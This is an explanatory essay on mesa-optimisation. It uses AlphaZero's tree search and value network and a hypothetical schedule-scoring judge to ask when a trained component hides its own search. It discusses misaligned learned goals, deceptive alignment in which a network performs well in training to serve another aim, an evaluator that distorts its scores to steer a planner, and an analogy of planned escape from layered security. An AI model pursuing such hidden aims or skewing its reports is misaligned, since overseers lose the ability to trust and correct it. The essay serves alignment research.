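# When does a trained planner or evaluator contain a hidden optimiser?

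## Planners, evaluators and optimisers that training can produce

In machine learning, an optimiser is a process that searches a set of options for one that scores well by some criterion. Programmers usually know where the optimisers in their systems are, because they wrote them. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described how training could produce, possibly without the programmers' knowledge, a neural network that runs its own search by a criterion nobody chose. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser.

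The possibility of a hidden optimiser is hard to assess in systems that already include a search. Many AI systems combine a trained component that proposes actions (the planner), a trained component that scores positions or plans (the evaluator) and a hand-written search program that calls both. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward, the planner is usually called the policy or actor, and the evaluator the value function or critic. Designers want the planner only to propose and the evaluator only to score. If either runs a search of its own, it is a hidden optimiser.

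### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is the plainest example of the design. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program little more than the rules of chess, shogi or Go and let it learn by playing against itself. The chess version then played 100 games against Stockfish, a conventional champion engine, without losing any.

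AlphaZero combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations selectively and keeps statistics on them. The tree search is ordinary code that training does not change. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's structure. In a single run from input to output, called a forward pass, twenty layers of computation transform a board position, and two small output stages, called heads, use the result. The policy head gives a probability for every move, and the value head gives one number, an estimate of how the game will end. The planner and evaluator are therefore two outputs of one shared computation, and a search inside the shared layers could feed both.

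Suppose AlphaZero has to move. The network runs once on the current position, and its policy output gives a knight check a probability of 0.6, a quiet rook retreat 0.1 and every other move less. The search then builds a tree of continuations and stores three figures for each move: the probability *P* from the policy output, the number of visits *N* so far, and the mean value *Q* of all the positions evaluated below that move. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists these three figures for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

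Each trip through the tree, or simulation, begins at the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest sum *Q* + *U*. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising and have had little attention. Its usual form is

$$U = c \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

where *c* is a constant and $N_{\text{total}}$ counts the visits to all the moves in that position. When the simulation arrives at a position that is new to the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it. The policy output supplies probabilities for the possible replies, and the value output supplies a score. (If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the score.) The search then passes the score back along the path to the root, and updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the way.

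This can overturn a first impression. Suppose *c* is 1, an unvisited move's *Q* counts as 0, and the first nine simulations all go through the knight check, giving it a mean value of 0.1. The check now scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.28, and the unvisited rook retreat scores 0 + 0.1 × 3/1 = 0.30, so the tenth simulation tries the retreat. If the positions that follow turn out well, the retreat's *Q* rises and it gets a growing share of later visits.

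AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. In match play it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, against some 70 million for Stockfish. When it reaches its simulation or time limit, the program plays the move with the most visits in a match, or picks a move at random in proportion to the visits in training. The whole system may well play the rook retreat even though the network on its own would have favoured the knight check.

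To follow a line of play, the search needs a way to determine which position results from each move. A component that provides this is called a world model. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), the computer scientist Yann LeCun, executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. AlphaZero needs no trained world model, since the rules of chess determine the next position exactly. DeepMind's later program MuZero learns one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as running the same loop over imagined states that a trained network produces. The general design is no longer limited to board games. In the slides of the April lecture, LeCun (2026) presents AMI Labs' agents as systems that use a world model to search for actions.

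### Base objective and mesa-objective

Gradient descent, rather than a programmer, sets the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of positions and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. For AlphaZero, the targets are the result of the game and the visit counts of the search. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with another batch. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each.

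Gradient descent is itself an optimiser, because it searches through possible parameter settings for one with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it uses to select parameters the base objective.

Very different computations can produce the same low loss. One network might store thousands of patterns that link features of a position to good moves. Another might work out, within its layers, what several moves lead to and choose between them. The second network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion by which it chooses is its mesa-objective. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP that the prefix comes from the Greek for "below" and is the counterpart of "meta", because the new optimiser is one level below the one the programmers started. The term describes the kind of algorithm the network runs, not a separate agent inside it. *Deep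 Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that any flexible model trained by gradient descent could become a mesa-optimiser, including one that learns to predict the next word of a text, because searching for a good answer can work better than memorising one for every situation.

Hubinger and colleagues express the relation between the two objectives in a pair of formulas:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

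Here θ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its behaviour with those parameters. On the left, training selects parameters by how well the resulting behaviour scores on the base objective. On the right, the network selects its behaviour according to the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear on the left, so training affects it only through the behaviour it produces. The formulas make the idealised assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best possible behaviour according to its mesa-objective, but the gap they show between the two objectives does not depend on that assumption.

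In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, in which case its objective has carried over as the designers hoped. It may also get lost, or it may navigate expertly to a red object. The last outcome is the worrying one, because the agent is still good at navigating mazes but uses that skill to pursue a goal the designers did not intend.

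In this thought experiment, an agent that heads for red objects need not be a mesa-optimiser, because a stored habit of turning towards red would take it to the same place in a simple enough maze. Hubinger conceded this on AXRP, using a similar example in which a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze. An observer who sees only a network's behaviour in training cannot tell whether it has an internal objective or a collection of rules of thumb. The maze example mostly concerns whether a network pursues the wrong thing, which is a separate question from whether it searches.

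### Where a hidden search would be

AlphaZero involves two optimisers that everyone agrees on, and either is easy to mistake for the one in dispute. One way to avoid confusing them is to remove the two known ones.

Gradient descent stops when training ends, so it does not run during a match against Stockfish, though its results remain in the parameters. The tree search does run during the match, at every move, between forward passes. It chooses among lines of play using a rule that programmers wrote, and anyone can print the tree to see which lines it examined. Researchers do not normally call this built-in search a mesa-optimiser, because training did not produce it.

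If we delete the search code as well, we are left with a network that turns a position into move probabilities and a value in one forward pass of twenty layers. It may do this by matching patterns. But if it represents several candidate moves, computes something about where they lead, and the comparison determines its output, then it runs a search that no programmer wrote. The debate over hidden optimisers is about this inner search, not the other two.

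It is hard to tell whether a given network contains a hidden optimiser, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes this point about most networks in use. When the host of AXRP asked Hubinger in 2021 how many trained networks were mesa-optimisers, he said he had no idea but guessed that most were not.

The answer matters because people's trust in a written search rests partly on being able to inspect it. LeCun (2024) wants systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and AMI Labs describes agents that plan sequences of actions subject to safety guardrails. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, LeCun's architecture includes a hard-wired cost that training cannot alter. But a written search can work only with what the trained parts supply. In AlphaZero, a move with a probability near zero gets few visits or none, and a position with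 an inflated value gets more. Silver and colleagues note that the search averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel. Errors that all went in the same direction would not cancel. A planner or evaluator with a search and an aim of its own could therefore skew the outcome while the record of the outer search looked orderly. In chess the result would be a lost game, but AMI Labs names industrial process control and healthcare among its intended uses. There, an aim that departs from the designers' only in unfamiliar conditions could do real damage before anyone noticed.

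### Three answers

Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that such a search is less likely to arise in a planner or evaluator that already has one around it, because the more optimisation the programmers build in, the less a network gains by adding its own. On this view, AlphaZero's network can make only quick judgements because the tree search already looks ahead.

Others think that training pushes every component towards optimising, whatever surrounds it. AlphaZero's value output has to predict how games between strong, searching players will end, and a network that could look even a few moves ahead would predict better. The tree search doesn't help the network look ahead within a forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues also give this view some support. They write that a network that had to play chess well with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search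 internally.

A different answer places the optimiser in the system as a whole. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimisation, which computes a new solution for each case, from amortised optimisation, in which a network learns from solved cases to map a problem straight to its solution. AlphaZero's network then looks like a store of results, the tree search optimises directly, and strong play comes from the combination. The post allows for exceptions. For some problems, solving them on the spot may be the best way to produce the right answer, and a network could learn to do that internally, although a powerful search is difficult to fit into a forward pass of fixed length with no loops. A search might also form across several passes, with each output becoming the next input.

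## What a component must do to count as an optimiser

The disagreement over AlphaZero's network is partly about what "optimiser" means. Researchers apply at least five criteria, and a network can meet one and fail another. Two example evaluators show where the criteria differ. The first is a chess value network like AlphaZero's, meaning the value output and the layers that feed it. The second is a hypothetical judge, a language model trained to read a proposed delivery schedule for a warehouse and return a score from 0 to 10. Both supply numbers that another part of the system uses to choose a move or a schedule.

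### Search by an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal structure, however it behaves. A bottle cap, their example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably but is not an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. The optimiser was the designer, who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

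Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings because, for any system, an observer can write down an objective that its behaviour maximises. They call this the behavioural objective, and define it as what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. For a bottle cap, it might be "1 for doing what the cap in fact does, 0 for anything else". The cap maximises this objective perfectly, but that doesn't show whether the cap is an optimiser.

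The chess value network meets half of this criterion, because it estimates the chance of winning, which is the sort of objective a search would use. Whether it also searches depends on how it computes the estimate. Suppose it receives the position after the rook retreat. If its layers count material, detect an exposed king and combine such features into a score of 0.3, it compares no options and is not an optimiser. It would be searching if its layers instead represented three replies open to the opponent, estimated where each leads, and passed on the value of the reply that is worst for AlphaZero.

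An evaluator can contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent whose evaluator scores each action by running a tree search over the network's internal representations of future states. TreeQN's designers built this search in, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network trained to score actions could learn a similar algorithm if it were flexible enough.

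The judge would count as an optimiser if, while reading the schedule, it worked out several other orders for the lorries, estimated the delays in each, and scored the proposed schedule by how close it came to the best one. It would not count if it only added up signs of a good schedule.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a footnote, they add that their real worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe goal. They assume that search provides enough structure to produce such a goal, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

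### Steering without search

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, thought the definition left out an important kind of optimisation. *Selection vs Control* describes a selection process as one that can construct an option, get direct feedback on its quality, and try another. Only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single attempt. During its one flight, the missile repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and every adjustment affects where it ends up.

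A thermostat is the simplest controller. It senses that the room is too cold and switches on the heating, without considering alternatives. Plants work like very complex thermostats, with no explicit target that an observer could point to. A guided missile may contain a simple model of where its target is going and still steer by formula, although Demski admits not knowing how real missiles work. The 2019 definition excludes all of these, along with the bottle cap. A chess program falls under both headings, because it has one game to play and chooses each move by search. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that stage.

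Control is harder to measure than selection. With a selection process, an observer can compare the output to an option picked at random. A controller brings about only one course of events, so the observer must decide what would have happened otherwise and which goal to measure success against.

Demski later widened the definition in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which uses "mesa-controller" for any learned strategy that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, reacts like a thermostat or has memorised what works. The reason is practical, since two systems that are equally effective at bringing about a bad outcome do the same damage whatever algorithms they use. Demski also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate search from other methods, because the methods differ by degrees. They range from brute-force search to search guided by rules of thumb, Newton's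 method (which improves a guess step by step), solving a problem by calculus with no trial and error, and finally decision trees and lookup tables.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that this covers every highly competent policy. Demski responded by exempting "totally myopic" systems, such as one that answers questions without steering the world in any particular direction, but was unsure how to define "totally myopic".

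The exemption seems to suit evaluators, which answer one question at a time, but having no memory is not enough to qualify. A simple thermostat has no memory either, yet it steers the room's temperature because each switch affects its next reading. AlphaZero's value network is in a similar loop, since its score for one position influences which position the tree search sends it next. But the network's role is closer to that of the thermostat's dial than the whole thermostat, because it sets what counts as better while the tree search makes the corrections. The judge has the same role when a planner revises its schedule to get a higher score. Neither evaluator is a controller by itself, although each could be part of one.

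Demski also considers a narrower test, under which an optimiser must represent its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to plan. A system without this separation might learn one bad habit, but there is little reason to expect it to learn a second that serves the same wrong goal. A value network may be hard to classify by this test, because its single output reflects both the goal of winning and the knowledge that a trapped bishop is weak, and the network need not represent the two separately.

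### Capable, but at the wrong thing

The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* proposes to stop asking about internal structure, partly because human beings, the standard example of a mesa-optimiser, may not fit the 2019 definition. In the discussion, the author suggests that people usually weigh no more than three or four alternatives, and that most of the thinking happens in the habits that bring those alternatives to mind. In addition, nobody has found an objective function that they could read out of a brain.

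The post's other counterexample is a small network that moves through an environment where it earns reward by opening chests with keys. Going to the nearest key works well in training. The network can do this with almost no search by using a simple rule, such as following the wall until a key comes into view and then heading for it. But in an environment with many keys and few chests, it could keep collecting more keys than it can use.

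On this view, the concern is whether a system remains capable in new conditions while its intended objective fails to carry over. The post uses the term "malign generalization" for the worst cases, in which the designers would have preferred the system to fail completely.

A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that the claim about search could be dropped, but not the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion training used to select it. Another participant distinguished three cases: harmful generalisation of any sort, behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of a wrong goal, and explicit search with an explicit world model and utility function. This participant wanted researchers to test safety proposals against wrong goals in general, because a tool that extracts the objective from a network's weights will not work if the weights contain no explicit objective.

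A third participant defended the importance of search with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape at every free moment. Carol never plans an escape but would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on a breakout. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, it will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, because all five would have to fail by chance. Bob, like Alice, will find a way to make them all fail at once. A system that runs mostly on habit can therefore be dangerous because of the small part of its behaviour that is planned.

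Evaluators fit the behavioural criterion badly. The key-collecting network demonstrates its ability by reaching keys, whereas an evaluator only returns numbers. If the judge learned from examples in which the good schedules also happened to be the confidently written ones, it may go on measuring confidence very accurately in new schedules and overlook late deliveries. A value network that learned from games in which extra material nearly always won may overrate a queen whose owner is about to be checkmated. In a broad sense both meet the criterion, because an ability has carried over and the intended standard has not. But neither needs to contain anything that pursues a goal. Consistent error in a score is not enough to make a component an optimiser, since a miscalibrated bathroom scale has that too.

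### Search by degrees

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against a yes-or-no answer to whether a component is an optimiser. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to calculate properly and relies on rules of thumb shaped by years of calculation. According to the post, networks probably contain a messy mix of such shortcuts and fragments of search, with no separate module that one could label "the optimiser".

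The argument for this is mostly about how much of the network a search would take up. A textbook search repeats one operation. A network without loops would need a new copy of that operation in layer after layer, and a few steps of tree search would probably improve its play less than filling the same layers with good shortcuts. The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Without tree search, its network has an Elo rating of 3,055, which the post puts above the best human players. The post acknowledges that this does not show that the network searches. The network could be simulating moves, or it could be using shortcuts instead.

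By this standard, both evaluators probably count to some extent. The value network may have learned that a certain arrangement of queen and king usually means mate in three, which is the stored result of a short calculation. The judge may have learned that two lorries due at one loading bay within ten minutes cause a delay, which is one step of a simulation stored as a rule.

The post supplies no scale, however, and is ambiguous about its main example. It says that the hurried grandmaster is not optimising at that moment, but it also likens current language models to the grandmaster and says that they already do some mesa-optimisation. A stored search result differs from a small search, even when both produce the same move. One testable prediction of the graded view is that networks trained on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold,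 will not rediscover the standard step-by-step solution. A reader replied that a network with enough layers might well do so, and one of the post's authors answered that such a finding would change their view considerably.

### Stored solutions

The remaining criterion looks at when the optimising takes place. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* can be put in two formulas. Direct optimisation, with *R* as the score of an answer *a* to a problem *x*, is

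$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_{a} R(x, a)$$

Amortised optimisation, with *f* as the network, φ as its parameters and *L* as the loss on problems $x_i$ with known solutions $a_i$, is

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, a_i\big)$$

All the optimising in the second formula is over φ, and it ends when training does.

The two approaches differ most when computing power is unlimited. A direct optimiser will then find the best answer to the problem, while an amortised one will find the best estimate of what its training data imply about the answer. If the data contain nothing good enough, more computing power will not help. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of time, whereas a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. According to the post, this difference matters for safety because, with enough computing power, a direct optimiser can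 behave in ways quite unlike anything it did before, while an amortised system will tend to stay close to its past behaviour.

Both evaluators are amortised in the way they learn, the value network from finished games and the judge from schedules that already have scores. An evaluator trained this way could still be an optimiser, because the second formula specifies only what *f* should output, not how to compute it. A value network that examines a few replies can satisfy the formula as well as one that matches patterns. "Amortised" describes how a network relates to its training data. To find out whether the network also optimises directly, researchers have to look at what it computes, which means applying the test of Hubinger and colleagues.

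### Gwern and Turner on AlphaZero

The idea of a network as a store of results is central to an online exchange between the writer Gwern Branwen and the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner had argued that trained systems do not aim at reward. Reward strengthens certain computations during training, and the finished system may pursue something else. Gwern thought this ignored systems that plan, and offered AlphaZero as an obvious exception.

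Turner did not accept the exception, arguing that a system that searches using an evaluator trained on reward does not necessarily optimise reward directly. It might instead optimise something that accompanied reward in training, such as capturing pieces. Turner would agree with Gwern if most of the optimising came from a tree search on the reward itself.

Gwern replies that, mathematically, Monte Carlo tree search converges on the best move if it runs for long enough. As the tree grows, it reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the true result, and the network's errors affect the averages less and less. If the network overrates captures, the search eventually finds which captures lose. The network is then a cache, a store of earlier results that saves time without changing what the search computes. Gwern also cites tree-search Go programs, which give up territory to make a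 win safer when ahead and gamble when behind, because the tree counts only wins and losses.

The convergence argument holds for unlimited search, but no real program has that. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) considers a program that must act after *n* simulations. When *n* is small, the network's errors can determine which moves the search looks at. Suppose the network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 0.001 and gives nearly all the rest to a quiet move with a mean value of 0.1. By the formula for *U*, with *c* again equal to 1 and an unvisited move's *Q* equal to 0, the sacrifice gets its first visit after about 12,000 simulations. AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move in training would not reach it, ignoring the random noise that is added to the root probabilities. A match search of several million positions would, but it could still miss such a move further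 down the tree, where each position gets far fewer visits.

With unlimited search, the program plays equally well with any network that gives every move some probability, even one whose value estimates favour the wrong outcomes. The argument from unlimited search therefore cannot show what a particular network contributes. It also depends on having the exact rules of the game. MuZero searches over states that a trained network predicts, so unlimited search would only find the best move in the network's version of the game.

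Turner's denial does not fit the whole of a game either. In the opening, almost every score in AlphaZero's tree comes from the network. Near the end, many lines reach checkmate or a draw, and the rules score them. Much of the search is then working on the reward itself, so Turner's condition may hold. The style of Go play that Gwern describes fits both views, since a value network that learned from wins and losses would also favour a safe win over a large one.

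AlphaZero with unlimited search and AlphaZero with 800 simulations would behave differently if someone reversed the payoffs after training, so that the player who is checkmated wins. With unlimited search, the program would immediately play to get checkmated. With 800 simulations, it would probably keep building a position that was strong under the old rules until lines in its search tree began to reach checkmate, and only then change course. Gwern is right about the hypothetical program with unlimited search, and Turner is largely right about the real one with 800 simulations.

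The word "cache" also suits AlphaZero's planner better than its evaluator, because the policy output learns from the search's visit counts, while the value output learns from the results of games, which depend on everything both players did afterwards. A participant in the forum discussion *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* notes that a network trained on visit counts learns which moves are worth examining deeply, and these may not be the moves that look most likely to win. For example, a type of sacrifice that usually fails but is occasionally brilliant is worth examining. In the original AlphaGo, the policy network that guided the search had learned to predict the moves of human experts, so it stored no search results. A true cache also reports when it has no stored answer, whereas a network returns a number for every position, however unfamiliar, without indicating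 whether that number is reliable.

Neither side of the exchange settles whether the network searches within its own layers. The network could store the results of a search without searching itself, or it could reproduce them by doing a small amount of search.

### What an evaluator could be choosing

A planner's options are the actions it might propose. An evaluator has a standard for good and bad but may have nothing to choose between, so we have to say what its options would be before asking whether it optimises.

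The options an optimiser compares could be possible continuations. A value network that compares the opponent's replies has such options, and so does a judge that generates rival schedules. Both are searching, even though the comparison produces a number rather than a move. Such a search could still serve the evaluator's intended purpose.

The options could also be the scores themselves, if a judge treats them as actions. It might represent what the planner will do if a schedule gets a 4 and if it gets an 8, then pick the score that leads to the outcome it ranks higher. A judge could also influence the planner out of habit, without comparing options, for instance by marking every first draft harshly because harsh marks led to better final drafts in training. Whether training encourages a judge to distort its scores in these ways depends on what it rewards. Hubinger and colleagues observe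 that training a model to predict the base reward selects for good predictions even where a bad prediction would have led to better behaviour. A judge trained only to match given scores therefore gains nothing by distorting them, though one trained on the quality of the final schedule might.

*Selection vs Control* notes that a clever search also has to decide which possibility to examine next, and that each examination uses computing time. A value network that looks ahead within twenty layers would have to be similarly selective about which replies it follows, though it might do this only to produce an accurate estimate.

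The table applies the five criteria to different versions of the two evaluators, with three simpler cases for comparison. "Broadly" means the component could keep measuring the wrong thing accurately without pursuing it.

| Component | Searches by an explicit objective | Steers | Could stay capable with the wrong objective | Degree of search | Optimises directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | None | No |
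| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | None | No |
| Key-collecting network | No | Yes | Yes | Low | No |
| Value network that matches patterns | No | No | Broadly | Low | No |
| Value network that compares replies | Yes | No | Broadly | Higher | Yes |
| Judge that adds up signs of a good plan | No | No | Broadly | Low | No |
| Judge that compares rival plans | Yes | No | Broadly | Higher | Yes |
| Judge that marks first drafts harshly to improve later ones | No | Yes | Yes | Low | No |
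| Judge that compares the effects of its scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher | Yes |

Candidate moves are the easiest of these options to look for inside a network, because the rules of the game fix what they are. Researchers can list the legal moves, check whether the layers represent where each one leads, and alter that representation to see whether the output changes. They have run such experiments on chess networks and a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. There is no such list for the judge, because its alternatives could be any schedule someone could write down.

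## The case that built-in search leaves no need for a hidden one

Some researchers expect a network like AlphaZero's to contain no search of its own, because the program around it already searches. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took this position in an online discussion of AlphaGo. He admitted that he could not prove it, but he saw no reason for training to produce a second planner inside the network when the program already had one. He also doubted that a network of that type could do something so complicated.

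### Work the tree search already does

Developers usually use far more computing power to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this favours tuning rules of thumb in advance over comparing options on the spot. Very varied tasks favour search instead. If programmers supply a strong search to run during a game, the network needs to do even less optimisation itself.

Suppose AlphaZero's value network misses that a rook move allows a knight fork. If the network played alone, the mistake would lose a piece. In the full program, the tree search tries the knight move a few simulations later, reaches a position where the loss is obvious, and lowers the rook move's average value. A network that could work out the fork within its own layers would save only those few simulations.

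Gradient descent might also fail to find an internal search that would help, because nearly every small step has to be an improvement. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place.

The argument is weaker for AlphaZero because the loss depends on the network's own outputs, not on how well the whole system plays. A more accurate value therefore lowers the loss even if the tree search would have corrected a less accurate one. In the AlphaGo discussion, another participant said that a value network trained to predict the results of search-guided games seemed more likely to search, and Byrnes agreed. The argument works better for TreeQN, the agent whose evaluator has a built-in tree search, because training scores the output after the search has run.

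A built-in search also lets programmers train the evaluator purely to predict. Suppose AlphaZero's search were too cautious, so that it played better with a value network that overrated attacks. Training that rewarded wins would preserve the exaggeration, whereas training for accurate prediction would remove it, because attacking positions win less often than the network predicts. Hubinger and colleagues add that training for prediction does not guarantee good predictions in unfamiliar conditions, because many different evaluators would fit the training data equally well.

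Writing the planner by hand doesn't settle what it will aim at either. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, imagines a system whose programmers write the learning and planning algorithm themselves and steer it with reward signals. They might want to write the goal "make paperclips" into the code, but the system starts with no concept of a paperclip and has to form one from patterns in its input. The programmers can therefore only send rewards and hope that the system connects them with the right concept. They know the planning algorithm, but not what it is planning for at any given time. This problem doesn't arise in chess, where the rules define checkmate, but elsewhere a system with no hidden search can still have an objective that nobody intended.

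### Keeping a component narrow

LeCun's proposed architecture has several trained modules. Byrnes is moderately optimistic that the world model can remain just a world model, and the value function just a value function, if programmers tailor each module's data structure and algorithm closely enough. He gave his reasons in a 2021 post, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, which concerns a world model trained only on prediction inside a larger system that plans. His argument covers only the world model, and he expects the larger system to be dangerous by default.

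The case begins with Byrnes's distinction between prediction, a guess about something that has not happened yet, and "postdiction", a guess about something already settled. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned by guessing the next word in existing texts, often written years before, so its guesses could not change the word. A forecaster that learns from whether its forecasts come true can sometimes improve its score by making them come true. Postdiction offers no such incentive, as long as nobody acts on the guesses in ways that affect the model's later data. Byrnes argues that most machine learning already works by postdiction, and that a model trained this way gradually becomes good at real prediction too.

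To work out how to adjust a network's million parameters, a programmer could run the network once unchanged, then rerun it with each parameter slightly changed in turn to see whether the score improved. This would take 1,000,001 runs. Backpropagation, the standard method, gets the same information from one forward and one backward pass by applying calculus to each operation in the network.

Byrnes thinks backpropagation is safer as well as more efficient than trial and error. Suppose a pattern of memory use accidentally disturbs the computer's hardware and overwrites the stored answer with the network's guess. Trial and error would reinforce the pattern because it improved the score. Backpropagation traces only the operations that programmers intended, so its calculation leaves out the accident, and training is as likely to drop the pattern as to keep it.

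Byrnes argues from these two conditions that the finished network's processing will probably stay "within-universe", meaning that no step is more likely to happen because of its expected effects on the outside world. The network would go through the same steps, for the same reasons, if it ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A physical robot that learns by repeating rewarded movements fails this test, since it repeats a movement because of what the movement did in the room. A network that learns from settled answers by backpropagation would gain nothing by taking such effects into account.

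This argument does not exclude hidden optimisers. Byrnes thinks they are hard to avoid in a predictor, because searching through several ways of interpreting the data can produce a better guess. If the search used a flawed criterion, the network would guess badly in unfamiliar conditions until further training corrected it. Byrnes regards that as a lack of ability, not a danger. Such a network is still a mesa-optimiser by the 2019 definition.

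In the discussion below the post, Hubinger objected that a network can act on the outside world even if training never rewarded it for doing so, because the simplest solution to the training task might work that way. He was particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a network performs well in training because this serves some other goal. Byrnes replied that a network with no ability to plan in the real world would be simpler and would guess just as well. Hubinger thought the skills that guessing requires, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies, might already provide that ability. Neither offered experimental evidence. Byrnes described his view that training would produce only within-universe processing as a low-confidence hunch, but he was much more confident that a network confined to such processing would be harmless.

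In an aside, Byrnes makes an exception for value functions. A common way to train them is temporal-difference learning, in which the system scores a state, acts on the score, and later updates the score based on what happened. The value function gives its score before the outcome is settled, so if the calculation had some unusual way to influence events, training could reward it for doing so.

AlphaZero falls between the two cases. Its network trains on positions from finished games, whose results can no longer change, but earlier versions of the network helped choose the moves that led to those results. The warehouse judge meets Byrnes's condition if it learns from scores people have already given to old schedules. It doesn't meet the condition if the planner revises a new schedule in response to the judge's score and the judge then learns from how the deliveries went.

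### Stored answers and time limits

A separate argument, which applies to both planners and evaluators, is that searching takes computation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a learned program that has to get through one long, complicated maze. The program could store every turn, which would make it long but quick to run, or it could contain a general method for solving mazes, which would be short but need much more computation. Training that favours short programs might produce the general method even if it only used one maze, but training that penalises running time favours the stored turns.

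Ivan Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) that ordinary training does not favour short programs strongly enough to produce search. He suggested that people associate search with simplicity because programmers like short code and usually care less about how long it runs. The shortest sorting program, for example, is probably one that shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Gradient descent instead works within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to produce the best approximate answer within those limits. Every option the network compares uses computation and memory that could have gone into better rules of thumb.

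Vendrov expected exceptions where rules of thumb are little help, as in randomly generated mazes. He was also less sure about AlphaZero's policy output. He did not expect it to search, but thought it might fail in unfamiliar positions in the same ways a search would, because it had learned to imitate the results of one.

However, a fixed limit on computation doesn't penalise a network for using all of it. AlphaZero's network runs all twenty layers for every position, and training doesn't reward it for finishing early. If simple rules settle an easy endgame in eight layers, the network can use the other twelve to compare moves without running any longer.

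If a hidden optimiser developed anyway, a real time penalty could also make its objective worse. Hubinger and colleagues note that pursuing a stand-in for the base objective often takes less computation than pursuing the base objective. In chess, an internal search that counted captured pieces would run faster than one that estimated the chance of winning, so the penalty would favour the cruder objective.

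### Can the smallest circuit be an optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues turned the idea about running time into a conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, which determines how long it takes if all the gates can work in parallel. For a task *T*, the smallest and shallowest circuits are

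$$C_{\text{size}} = \arg\min_{C \text{ solves } T} \text{size}(C), \qquad C_{\text{depth}} = \arg\min_{C \text{ solves } T} \text{depth}(C)$$

The conjecture, which they call speculative, is that neither can be a mesa-optimiser.

In *Open question* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit for a task could be a "daemon", meaning an optimiser that does the task only because doing so serves its own goals. Suppose a circuit forecasts the weather, and some of its gates compute whether forecasting well currently serves its goals. If the answer is always yes, a circuit without those gates will make the same forecasts, so the original was not the smallest. The smaller circuit also cannot decide to stop forecasting well.

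Christiano's intuition rules out reasoning about whether to do the task, but not a search that helps do it. If the smallest chess circuit contained an efficient tree search and no ulterior goal, that would refute the 2019 conjecture but not Christiano's intuition.

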